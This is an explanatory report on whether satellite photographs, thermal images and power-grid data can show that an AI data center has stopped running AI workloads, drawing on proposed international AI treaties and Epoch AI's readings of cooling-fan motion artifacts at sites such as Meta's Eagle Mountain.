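# Satellite and power-grid signals of whether a data center has stopped running AI workloads

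## What a halted data center looks like from outside

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train or run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, usually on many synchronized chips. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Both take a lot of electricity. A site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much as a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organization that maps these sites. Epoch AI can map them partly because their cooling equipment is too large to hide easily.

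A halt at a data center means the end of AI workloads there, whether the operator switches the machines off, leaves them idle or gives them other work. If a company or government announces a halt, inspectors inside the building could examine the machines, but outside observers have to rely on the electricity going in and the heat coming out. Satellites can photograph the fans and the substation. Thermal infrared sensors detect radiation from warm surfaces, which an analyst can use to estimate the temperature of a roof or vent. A utility can measure the load on its own lines. How much this evidence can establish depends on how far the power and heat fall when the AI work ends.

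### From the transmission line to the cooling fan

Electricity reaches a large site over a high-voltage transmission line, and transformers in a substation step the voltage down. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the route at a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). The site has five buildings of around 30 MW, each with four halls. Three main switchboards of about 3 MW each serve every hall. Smaller switchboards divide that supply among panels of up to 197.5 kW, which feed the racks. A rack of 36 GPUs is allotted roughly 49 kW. Its power supplies lose about 4% converting alternating current to direct current, and the GPUs take most of what is left.

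Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. Their transistors charge and discharge tiny capacitances, and the energy ends up as heat in the silicon. The light that carries data out through optical fiber accounts for a negligible share. A server drawing 3 kW therefore warms the building as much as a 3 kW heater would. The fans, pumps and compressors that remove the heat also run on electricity, which becomes heat too. Once temperatures have settled, a site that draws 130 MW must get rid of very nearly 130 MW of heat, so a perfect heat sensor would give almost the same reading as an electricity meter.

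Two designs for moving that heat are common. In an air-cooled hall, like the one modeled in *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026), air circulates past the servers and over a chilled-water coil. The water carries the heat to a bank of chillers, which are refrigeration machines that push it outdoors. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant runs to the chips. The chain in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) has two sets of pumps, heat exchangers, chillers and finally cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. Other sites use dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. Meta's site is a hybrid in which liquid draws heat off the GPUs and cooling racks next to them pass it to the building's air.

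A distant observer sees a looser match between electricity and heat than the physics suggests. Cooling towers release much of their heat in water vapor, so their exhaust can be cooler than the exhaust from an equally busy site with dry cooling. Some heat also escapes from transformers and cables without passing through the cooling plant. Epoch AI allows for this when it infers a site's capacity from its cooling units, assuming that cooling capacity falls between IT power and facility power.

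IT power is the electricity that the servers, chips and network equipment draw. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and losses. Epoch AI puts it at typically about 1.3 times IT power, but the ratio varies. Epoch AI's current method assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Meta planned on 2.7 MW for computing and 0.3 MW for mechanical systems at each main switchboard, a ratio of about 1.1.

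### One site in four states

For example, with the 1.3 factor, a site whose IT equipment is rated at 100 MW draws 130 MW when everything runs at its limit, and 30 MW of that is overhead. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) treats about 5% of a facility's rated power as constant regardless of how much computing is running. This covers loads such as lighting, backup battery systems and distribution losses, and comes to 6.5 MW here. The other 23.5 MW of overhead is cooling, which this example assumes rises and falls in proportion to IT power.

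Such a site can be working, idling, busy with something other than AI, or switched off.

The power a working GPU draws depends on its workload. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran image models on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs, each time in the configuration that gave the highest throughput. The chips drew from 36% to 97% of their rated power. The low end came from a model that makes the chip perform many small operations and wait between them. Whole sites also draw less than their rated power. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs at a US national laboratory and used the results to simulate complete data centers. With every server occupied, the simulated training site peaked at about 73% of its rated power and the inference site at 80%. A fully occupied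 100 MW site might therefore draw 73 to 80 MW of IT power.

Idle power is what servers draw when they are on but doing no useful work. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 rated at 700 W, and took 420 W as the idle draw of a server rated at 3,520 W. The server's idle draw is 12% of its rating, which corresponds to 12 MW at the example site.

The real floor is probably higher, partly because a GPU with a program loaded on it does not settle to its lowest power level, even if the program does nothing. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports that a bare H100 draws 71.8 W, but 121.7 W once a program has opened a session on it, as the clock speed jumps from 345 to 1,980 MHz. On GPUs in production use the gap was wider, 74.7 W against 145.5 W. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tracked 756 GPUs for 31 days and found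 the same effect in all six types. They also kept a loaded GPU inactive for 2,048 seconds, more than half an hour, and its power never came down. Newer hardware seems to behave the same way, since their energy figure for a 44-second pause on a B200 works out to roughly 220 W, about 22% of the chip's rating. Applied to the H100 servers, the loaded figures raise the example site's floor to between 17 and 20 MW.

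The other reason is the site's equipment besides GPUs and their host processors. The 420 W figure leaves out peripherals. Power draw also falls much less in ordinary servers than in GPUs when they idle. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) found that an idle Intel server drew 54% of its maximum power and an idle AMD server 66%. Meta budgeted 8% of its power for the network, and budgeted support servers at 10% of the GPU servers' power. If the 100 MW site has the same mix, and if its network gear keeps drawing its full share (a pessimistic guess), the site idles at about 23 MW with nothing loaded and at 27 to 30 MW with programs loaded. These estimates add up component measurements, so a meter reading from a real idle site would be better evidence.

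A site running non-AI work can draw almost any level of power. Zand and colleagues ran six scientific codes, including simulations of molecules and of electrons in solids, on the same GPUs that they used for AI. Switching a site to such work would count as a halt, but its power draw might hardly change. The type of chip gives at most a hint about whether an operator's claim to have switched is plausible. A central routine in one electronic-structure calculation ran 16 times slower on a B300 than on a B200, so an operator who claimed to have filled a B300 site with that kind of physics would need to explain why.

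With the servers off, only the constant part of the overhead can remain, and the operator can switch off much of that as well.

| State of the site | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Working, every chip at its rating | 100 | 130 |
| Working, all servers busy with typical AI jobs | 73–80 | 97–105 |
| Non-AI work | from just above idle to 100 | up to 130 |
| Idling, programs loaded | 17–30 | 28–44 |
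| Idling, nothing loaded | 12–23 | 21–35 |
| Switched off | 0 | 0–6.5 |

A site that goes from typical AI work to idling thus sheds somewhere between half and four fifths of its facility power. Nobody with a meter would miss that. The trouble starts at the bottom of the range, where an idle site and a lightly used one overlap. Chaudhary and colleagues give a straight-line fit to the simulated 10 MW training site, and scaled up to 100 MW it reads

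IT power ≈ 12 + 59 × (fraction of servers at work), in MW.

At 20% use, the site would draw 24 MW, which is within the possible idle range of 12 to 30 MW. That 18 MW of uncertainty is enough power to run about 30% of the servers, or more than 30,000 GPUs at a site full of H100s. Measuring the site's idle draw while someone trustworthy confirmed that it was idle would reduce the uncertainty.

### The cooling follows late

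The chips' electricity use can drop sharply in a second. Cooling falls more slowly because air, metal and water hold heat. *Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (2025) models the heat stored in the racks, the aisles and the equipment, along with a tank of chilled water that the operator can fill and draw on later.

Chaudhary and colleagues assume that cooling power stays constant for the first 90 seconds after a change in IT power. Air-handling power then closes about 63% of the remaining gap to its new level every 60 seconds, and chiller power does the same every 120 seconds. If IT power at the example site suddenly falls from 100 MW to 12, facility power drops at once from 130 MW to 42 and stays there for 90 seconds. Two minutes later it is near 27 MW, and after ten minutes it has settled at about 21. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers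 in EnergyPlus* (2026) gives a similar timescale for cooling-water temperature, which in simulation returned to within 0.1 degrees of its target in under seven minutes after a step in the load. Both results come from models, and Chaudhary and colleagues leave a check against metered cooling power to future work.

A ten-minute lag makes little difference to a satellite that passes once a day, but it complicates matching a power record to thermal camera images. A large enough tank of chilled water could lengthen the lag. Weather is a bigger problem. In the same model, a day 12 °C warmer increases the electricity used for cooling by a quarter of its value at the 15 °C reference temperature. At the example site under full load, that would add about 6 MW, so facility power can drift by several megawatts while the computing stays the same.

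### Finding a site and confirming that it has stopped

Most published work on observing data centers from outside is about finding them or estimating their size. Evidence that works well for finding a site can be useless for confirming that it has stopped. Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations, all of which remain in place after a halt. A photograph that proves a site's existence, and even its capacity, may look the same whether or not the chips are running.

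In other ways, confirming a halt at a known site is easier than finding a hidden one. The observer has an address, can order images of it, and can compare the site with its own past instead of with every warehouse in the county. If the operator cooperates, the observer can also get a baseline for each operating state. But the operator of a known site knows that people are watching, while the owner of a hidden site can only suspect it.

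*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating AI computers and checking what known computers are doing as separate policy goals. To locate them, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to looking for secret data centers, which they think may be hard to detect. Even data centers that nobody is trying to hide are not all catalogued. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30% to 78%. So even if a halt at one site is verified, the work may have moved to another.

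### Load, purpose and pretense

For a known site, three questions need separate answers. Is there load? Is the load AI? Is the appearance contrived?

Power draw and heat are direct evidence of whether a data center is under load. In the example, 100 MW and 30 MW are easy to tell apart with a meter, and perhaps with a good thermal image. It is much harder to tell whether the load is AI, since the same chips can run a language model or a protein simulation at overlapping power levels. The fine-grained pattern of the power draw may help, but Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying chip activity from measures such as power consumption will be difficult when the other side is a well-resourced state. They think it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then collect correctly labeled examples.

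Whether the appearance is contrived comes up even when the other answers look clear, and an operator can cheat in either direction.

One way to mislead an observer is to make a running data center look halted. Computation that isn't declared to the party checking is called covert compute, and a site can hide only so much of it because it uses electricity and gives off heat. An operator might keep a fraction of the servers working and describe the result as idling, which the overlap in the table makes possible. It might use on-site generation, meaning electricity made at the data center, which doesn't appear in the public grid's load data, though the heat would remain. Or it might fill a cold-water tank beforehand so that it can run the chillers less while a satellite is overhead.

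An operator can also make a stopped site look busy by running a decoy load, which is electricity used to make a site appear to be doing more useful work than it is. Any heater can provide this load, and so can the chips themselves. Meta's engineers wrote filler computation for a legitimate purpose, power smoothing (keeping the site's draw steady), and it consumes nearly 800 W per GPU while producing nothing. An operator might want a decoy to keep rivals from learning about a pause, to hold on to a power allocation, or to hide that its AI work has moved elsewhere.

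Faking activity after a halt doesn't undo the halt, but an operator can also use decoy work beforehand to fake one. Suppose the example site has real work for only a fifth of its servers, and the operator runs filler work in the months before the deadline to raise the draw to 100 MW. On the agreed day, it stops the filler but keeps every AI job running. IT power falls to about 24 MW, and outsiders record a drop of three quarters. An observer who measured only the size of the drop would wrongly conclude that the site had halted. Comparing the remaining draw with a known idle floor would reveal that it was still working.

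### Why a halt needs repeated observation

A single reading covers only one moment, and data centers restart quickly. In laboratory measurements by Vercellino and colleagues, fine-tuning jobs (further training of an existing model) took about three minutes to load and start running. An idle server with a model already loaded can answer a request almost immediately.

Ordinary variation in power draw also misleads observers, even when the operator isn't trying to deceive them. The simulated 10 MW training site with 20% average use had a median draw of 2.2 MW over the year and a peak of 6.1 MW, so it would have looked nearly empty in an ordinary hour.

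Repeated observations help expose hidden work, provided they are made at random times. Suppose a site secretly works for six hours in every 24, and any observation during those hours would expose it. One random observation has a 75% chance of missing the work. Ten independent observations have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of all missing it, and thirty have about a 0.02% chance. But satellites follow predictable orbits, so an operator can work out the revisit time, which is the interval between two chances to image the same place. If the operator confines the work to those intervals, taking more images won't expose it. A meter that records continuously leaves no such intervals, though it covers only the electricity that passes through it.

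## What proposed AI treaties expect satellites and power data to show

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty that would use satellites, thermal images and power data. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors.

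Companies could keep running existing models, so most data centers would still draw power and give off heat, and a warm roof would not indicate a violation. Article VII requires a shutdown only as a fallback. If the coalition's technical body decides that it cannot rule out prohibited work on some hardware, the owner must power that hardware off, and the coalition must continually verify that it stays off.

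### The powered-off clause

Article VII provides for this checking by on-site inspectors or any other method the technical body approves. That could include remote monitoring, but Scher and colleagues don't expect much from it alone. They compare it with monitoring under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants but not enter the plants. They think similar monitoring at a data center's perimeter would give "some clues" from power draw, heat and network traffic. For reasonable assurance, they want some mix of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and controls built into the chips.

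The proposed treaties may understate how much remote signals can show in the one case where the hardware is supposed to be off. The 100 MW example site draws 21 to 44 MW when it idles and at most 6.5 MW when the servers are off, so an operator can hide far less work by claiming the site is off than by claiming it is idle.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, so a cluster of that size could almost fit within the allowance for lighting, backup batteries and losses. By the draft treaty's arithmetic, which assumes that the chips reach half their peak speed, 5,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. An outside check would be much stronger if the operator also had to cut power to everything else in the building, because any substantial load would then be a violation.

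### Looking for sites that nobody declared

The draft relies on remote signals mostly in other articles. Article II counts satellite, aerial and thermal imagery among the "national technical means" (an old arms-control term for a state's own intelligence gathering) that each country may use to check on the others. Article X forbids countries to interfere with those means or deliberately conceal things from them.

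The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would use satellites and power data mainly to find undeclared chips. Every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful to foreign verifiers looking for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no help at 100. They also rate power monitoring as very useful at 10,000 and above, but give it no rating at 1,000. Since 10,000 is 625 times the limit of 16, neither method works for most of the range the treaty covers. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, tips from whistleblowers and inspections.

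Satellites could detect large data centers by their size and by the substations and large transmission lines they need, which are visible even in public satellite images. A developer could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. Some ordinary factories draw comparable amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center. They also expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

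### The other proposals

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals by the problem each addresses: keeping monitored sites within the rules, keeping new chips under control, or finding hidden capacity. They list satellites, aircraft and utility power data as ways to find hidden capacity. Their list of measures for sites already under control includes power sensors installed at the site, but none of those three.

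*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, is an early statement of the approach. Koopmanschap and Barten say its methods include satellites, aircraft and power monitoring to find data centers, and inspectors to check them. Scher and Thiergart cite it as prior work on thermal imaging, but they doubt its suggestion that power use could expose secret data centers. They argue that a state could split a job for 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They think a government could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%.

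Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about infrared satellites. They rate the feasibility of detecting working data centers this way as high and put the time needed at less than a year. A high rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. It doesn't measure accuracy, and it assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of their ratings.

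The thermal signature described in these proposals is a temperature that stays within a narrow range all day, because the chips and cooling run around the clock. This could help distinguish a data center from an office block, which cools down at night. It would be a poor test of whether AI workloads have stopped, since an idling site also draws steady power and needs steady cooling. An analyst would have to look for a drop in the level of heat instead.

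One measure in the same catalogue, unplugging a whole data center from its main and backup power supplies, comes close to proving a halt. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could probably verify this from the site's power draw and knowledge of its on-site generation, or potentially from thermal images. Unplugging the building would also stop any important non-AI computing there. If the operator unplugged only the AI chips, Scher and Thiergart would want cameras or physical inspections, though power and cooling data might be enough where AI and non-AI chips have very different needs.

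*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten find that its search methods include satellites and aircraft but not power monitoring. It uses power measurements at monitored sites instead, to help check what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) uses power data both to search for sites and to check chip activity at monitored ones. All of these proposals also include challenge inspections, which one country can request when it suspects a site in another, so a suspicious image or meter reading can lead to a visit.

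The table compares the role of remote signals in each proposal. Its entries for Wasil, Baker and Harack follow Koopmanschap and Barten's classification.

| Proposal | To find sites | To trigger an inspection | To prove a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, aircraft, power data | Possible, through challenge inspections | Not listed |
| Scher and Thiergart | Satellites, power data | Possible, through challenge inspections | Likely workable if the whole site is unplugged |
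| Baker and colleagues | Satellites, aircraft | Possible, through challenge inspections | Not listed |
| Harack and colleagues | Satellites, aircraft, power data | Possible, through challenge inspections | Not listed |
| Scher and colleagues | Satellites, aircraft, power data | Yes, explicitly | Only as a supplement, unless the technical body approves more |

### Where the 10 MW threshold comes from

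Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find data centers down to about 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection gets sharply worse below that size. If operators actively conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The physical explanation is that smaller sites need less conspicuous cooling equipment. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs large chiller plants or rows of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

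The evidence that satellites can find data centers comes from one classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that someone who tried harder might find smaller sites.

With only four small sites in the sample, a classifier that could find 30% of such sites would still miss all four about a quarter of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. And its perfect record on large data centers doesn't measure how often it mistakes other buildings for data centers.

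The conversion from megawatts to chips will also go out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site that stays just under 10 MW could have about 2.5 times as much computing power after two years.

In power data, a 10 MW load that stays flat day and night stands out, but a utility can't tell much about what the electricity is used for, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines have flat loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

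### Why finding a site is different from seeing it stop

Clymer's 10 MW threshold concerns telling data centers apart from other buildings, so it isn't evidence that a treaty could rely on satellites to confirm a halt at larger sites. Cooling towers, like the other fixed equipment that Epoch AI looks for, stay in place after a halt. Testing whether satellites can confirm a halt would require images of the same data centers when they were working, idling and switched off, with a reliable record of which state each image shows.

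The threshold doesn't carry over to power data either. A utility searching for hidden data centers has to distinguish them from other large power users such as paper mills. At a known site, however, a meter can show a 1 MW site shutting down as clearly as a 100 MW one, provided that it covers every supply. Small sites that satellites would never find may therefore be easy to monitor once somebody has declared them.

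At the 100 MW example site, uncertainty about idle power is large enough to hide more than 30,000 running H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find a standalone cluster a third that size. At the chip speed the draft treaty assumes, 30,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. A state that wanted to break the ban might therefore do better to hide the work in a well-known data center that had supposedly gone idle than to build a secret one.

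Satellites could miss a short run in any case. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 H100s working together could complete a banned run in under three hours. An operator with a switched-off site of that size could start it up, finish the run and shut it down again between two satellite images.

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about shutdown as a last resort. If all the chips are in controlled facilities, an operator can cut the power to each facility from a single point, and they regard this as reliable even when every subtler check has failed. It probably is a reliable way to stop the chips, but that does not mean a rival government could know that the operator had cut the power and kept it off. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

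### Signals that lead to inspections

The proposers can fairly respond to much of this by saying that remote signals don't have to prove anything. In the draft treaty, satellite images and power data identify places worth visiting, and inspectors then confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat satellites as a first filter. Mistakes are more acceptable in a filter than in a proof because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary visit.

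Remote signals could work well for detecting activity at a site that is supposed to be off. If thermal images show a hot roof, or a utility records 40 MW, the reading contradicts the owner's claim and justifies a visit. A cold roof and a low meter reading are less informative, because the operator might be using another source of power or working between satellite passes. A treaty that uses remote signals only to trigger visits still needs another way to reassure people when the signals show no activity.

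False alarms could also waste inspections. If analysts checked ten switched-off sites in one country every day and wrongly saw activity on 1% of checks, they would raise about 36 false alarms a year. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, though the two leading powers could agree to raise the limit. False alarms matter less at sites where inspectors are already present and more at military and intelligence sites, where Scher and colleagues would accept less physical access for foreigners and rely more on automated methods.

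Getting a challenge inspection approved could be harder than finding grounds for one. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must agree by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. If the council approves a visit, the host has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. They could catch someone removing chips, but they couldn't undo a training run that ended before they arrived.

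### When a country refuses

The draft has no clause specifically about refusing an inspection, so a country that is turned away would have to use the general dispute procedure. The accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the dispute continues, the Executive Council can take it up. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Those decisions need consensus too, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

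Article XII allows any member to take protective actions on its own, without waiting for the council, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, the country should first try milder measures such as sanctions. The council reviews whether the action complies with the article.

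Scher and colleagues cite two standoffs over inspections that turned out differently. Iraq's failure to comply with UN weapons inspectors led to a bombing campaign in 1998. The International Atomic Energy Agency acted on intelligence from member states and required a special inspection of North Korea over undeclared plutonium production. North Korea later withdrew from the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons program.

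If a government refuses an inspection, the satellite images and power data that other governments collected to decide whether a visit was worthwhile may become the main evidence for sanctions or an attack. A hot roof would be weak evidence for bombing a data center, especially when the owner could be running permitted inference or a weather model. The refusal would add to the suspicion, but a government might also turn inspectors away to protect military secrets.

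Deciding when to end protective actions raises the same difficulty. Under Article XII, they must end once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ceased, the target country verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or the acting country decides that the threat has passed. If the chips are still there and inspectors still cannot get in, the coalition or the acting country has to judge from outside the site whether the work has ceased or the threat has passed.

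## Cooling fans in satellite photographs: Epoch AI and Meta's Eagle Mountain site

Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of 96 AI data centers, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. At a few sites, it has also used the cooling fans to judge whether the machines inside are running. Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, is one of the clearest cases.

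### From a photograph to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* begins with finding the site. Analysts use news reports and permits to look for the buildings in satellite images. A report of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, led them to freshly cleared land, where the buildings matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Someone checking whether a known site has stopped running AI workloads can skip this step.

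The analysts then identify the type of cooling. Each pixel in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites is about ten meters across on the ground, which is enough to date a new roof but not to see a fan. To see fans, Epoch AI wants pixels of 30 cm or less, and it buys those images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, with 24 on each unit at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Confusing two types can make the estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

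Next comes the cooling model. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. An analyst counts and measures these in the image, then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead corrects for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Facility power is then IT power multiplied by the site's peak ratio of facility power to IT power.

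One building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

Estimates don't usually agree that closely. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, based on company statements, chip counts and cooling equipment. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Permits for backup generators offer another check, although some operators install much less backup power than the site needs at its peak.

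Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice the model's figure or half of it, depending on the operating point. In *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, Jacobs reported an earlier wording that tied the factor of two to fan speed. A faster fan removes more heat because it pulls more air through the same unit. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it tuned the model using some of the same reference data, which partly explains the close match.

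The model also doesn't cover designs like Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

All these figures describe capacity, the most that the equipment could support. Actual use is lower even in normal times, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The formula doesn't measure use, so its result would be the same after a halt.

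### How a turning fan gets its colors

The evidence of use comes from the way satellite cameras record color. Many of them capture red, green and blue a moment apart, as different parts of the detector sweep over the same ground. Software then lines up the three images so that the roads and roofs match, but anything that moved in the meantime appears in a different place in each color. Satellogic, a satellite operator, illustrates this in its documentation with an airplane on a runway and cars on a motorway.

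Satellogic's examples don't include fans, but the same thing should happen to a fan blade. The tips of a 5.5 m fan making two turns a second move at about 125 km/h, as fast as the cars. A pale blade may cover one part of the fan opening in the red picture and another part in the blue, which would leave a reddish patch and a bluish patch in the combined image. A stationary fan looks the same in all three pictures and comes out gray.

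Color fringes can also appear without motion. Satellogic notes that clouds and the tops of very tall buildings shift between colors because the satellite views them from slightly different angles. To guard against this, an analyst can check whether the fixed housing around the fan has the same fringes.

It is harder to tell how fast a fan is turning. Suppose a fan has six blades and the camera records two colors a tenth of a second apart. At 50 turns a minute, the blades advance 30 degrees between the two pictures, half the gap between one blade and the next, and the colors separate clearly. At 150 turns a minute, the blades advance 90 degrees, but the image looks the same as at 50 because the blade pattern repeats every 60 degrees. At 100 turns a minute, each blade lands where the next one was, and the fan appears to have stopped. That would be an unlucky coincidence, but a row of fans under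 one controller could all be running at that speed.

Small fans are also hard to see. At 30 cm per pixel, the Omaha fans are about 18 pixels across, but a one-meter fan would be only about three.

### Two photographs of Eagle Mountain

Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates the site's IT power at 133 MW and its cost at $5.0 billion. The site has two buildings and uses dry coolers. Epoch AI has two high-resolution satellite images of it.

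In September 2025, a small number of the fans showed colored motion artifacts. Construction equipment was still around the buildings and the ground was unfinished, so Epoch AI concluded that Meta was testing the site. It assumed both buildings would be operational 90 days later, and dated the start of operation to December 7. In May 2026, many of the fans showed colors and cars were parked at the entrances. Epoch AI calls this "strong evidence" that both buildings are operational.

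That seems a fair reading for a new data center, because Meta has little reason to finish a $5 billion site, staff it, run most of its fans and then leave the chips idle. But the reading depends heavily on this assumption, which would no longer hold after an announced halt. Meta would then have a stated reason to leave the chips idle, and the observer would be trying to find out whether it had done so.

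Fans can also turn before a data center opens, because engineers often test a new cooling plant with electric heaters in place of the servers. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes a satellite image showing color on a small number of fans at a site in Alabama, but still lists the site's operating power as zero. According to a September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's dataset on Globaia's website, the image dates from February 2026, and Epoch AI assumed that the building became operational 30 days later. Epoch AI had assumed a delay of 90 days after seeing much the same thing at Eagle Mountain.

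The Globaia copy contains a few more judgments based on fans. Epoch AI cited colored artifacts at a CoreWeave building in Chester, Virginia, and at Google's site in Arcola, Virginia, where it also had direct visual confirmation. For a site in Batam, Indonesia, it relied partly on a video posted by the site's developer showing fans moving at all three buildings.

At other sites, "operational" status often depends on how much time has passed. Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* counts a building in Tennessee as operational because the structure had been complete for about six months and there was no construction activity around it. At a Huawei site in China, Epoch AI allowed three months for fitting out. These are sensible ways to estimate when capacity becomes available, but they can't detect that a site has stopped.

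### What the fans would do after a halt

A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the flow of outdoor air over its coils multiplied by how much that air warms up, so fan activity depends on the weather as well as on the computers.

Suppose the air always leaves the coils at 45 °C. It warms by 10 degrees on a 35 °C afternoon and by 30 degrees on a 15 °C day, so removing the same heat takes three times as much air on the hot afternoon. Suppose also that the site gives off a third as much heat when idle as when busy, which is within the range for the 100 MW example site. The table gives the airflow needed, as a percentage of what a busy site needs at 35 °C.

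| State of the site | 0 °C | 15 °C | 35 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 22% | 33% | 100% |
| Idling | 7% | 11% | 33% |
| Switched off | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

An idling site in a heat wave needs as much air as a busy site on a mild spring day, so an analyst comparing photographs from before and after the halt would have to account for the temperature on both days.

Counting the moving fans may not help much either. An operator can supply a third of the full airflow by running a third of the fans at full speed or all of them at a third of full speed. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the first option takes 33% of full fan power and the second about 4%. Operators with variable-speed fans therefore have good reason to keep all of them turning. After a halt that left the machines idle, as many fans could show colors as before.

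If the machines were off, almost all the fans could stop, which would be much better evidence. A site that depends on its fans can't run a heavy load for long without them because it would overheat, although a tank of chilled water could absorb the heat for a while. The load is therefore probably low if every fan is still. Fans could be turning because the site is training a model, simulating the weather or idling on a hot day.

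Ordinary photographs need daylight and a clear sky, so an operator could run the chips at night and shut them down before the satellite's morning pass. There is also no good measure of how often analysts misread the fans. Epoch AI gives error ranges for its capacity model but none for its judgments about fan colors.

### Still fans at Lake Mariner and snow at Zhangbei

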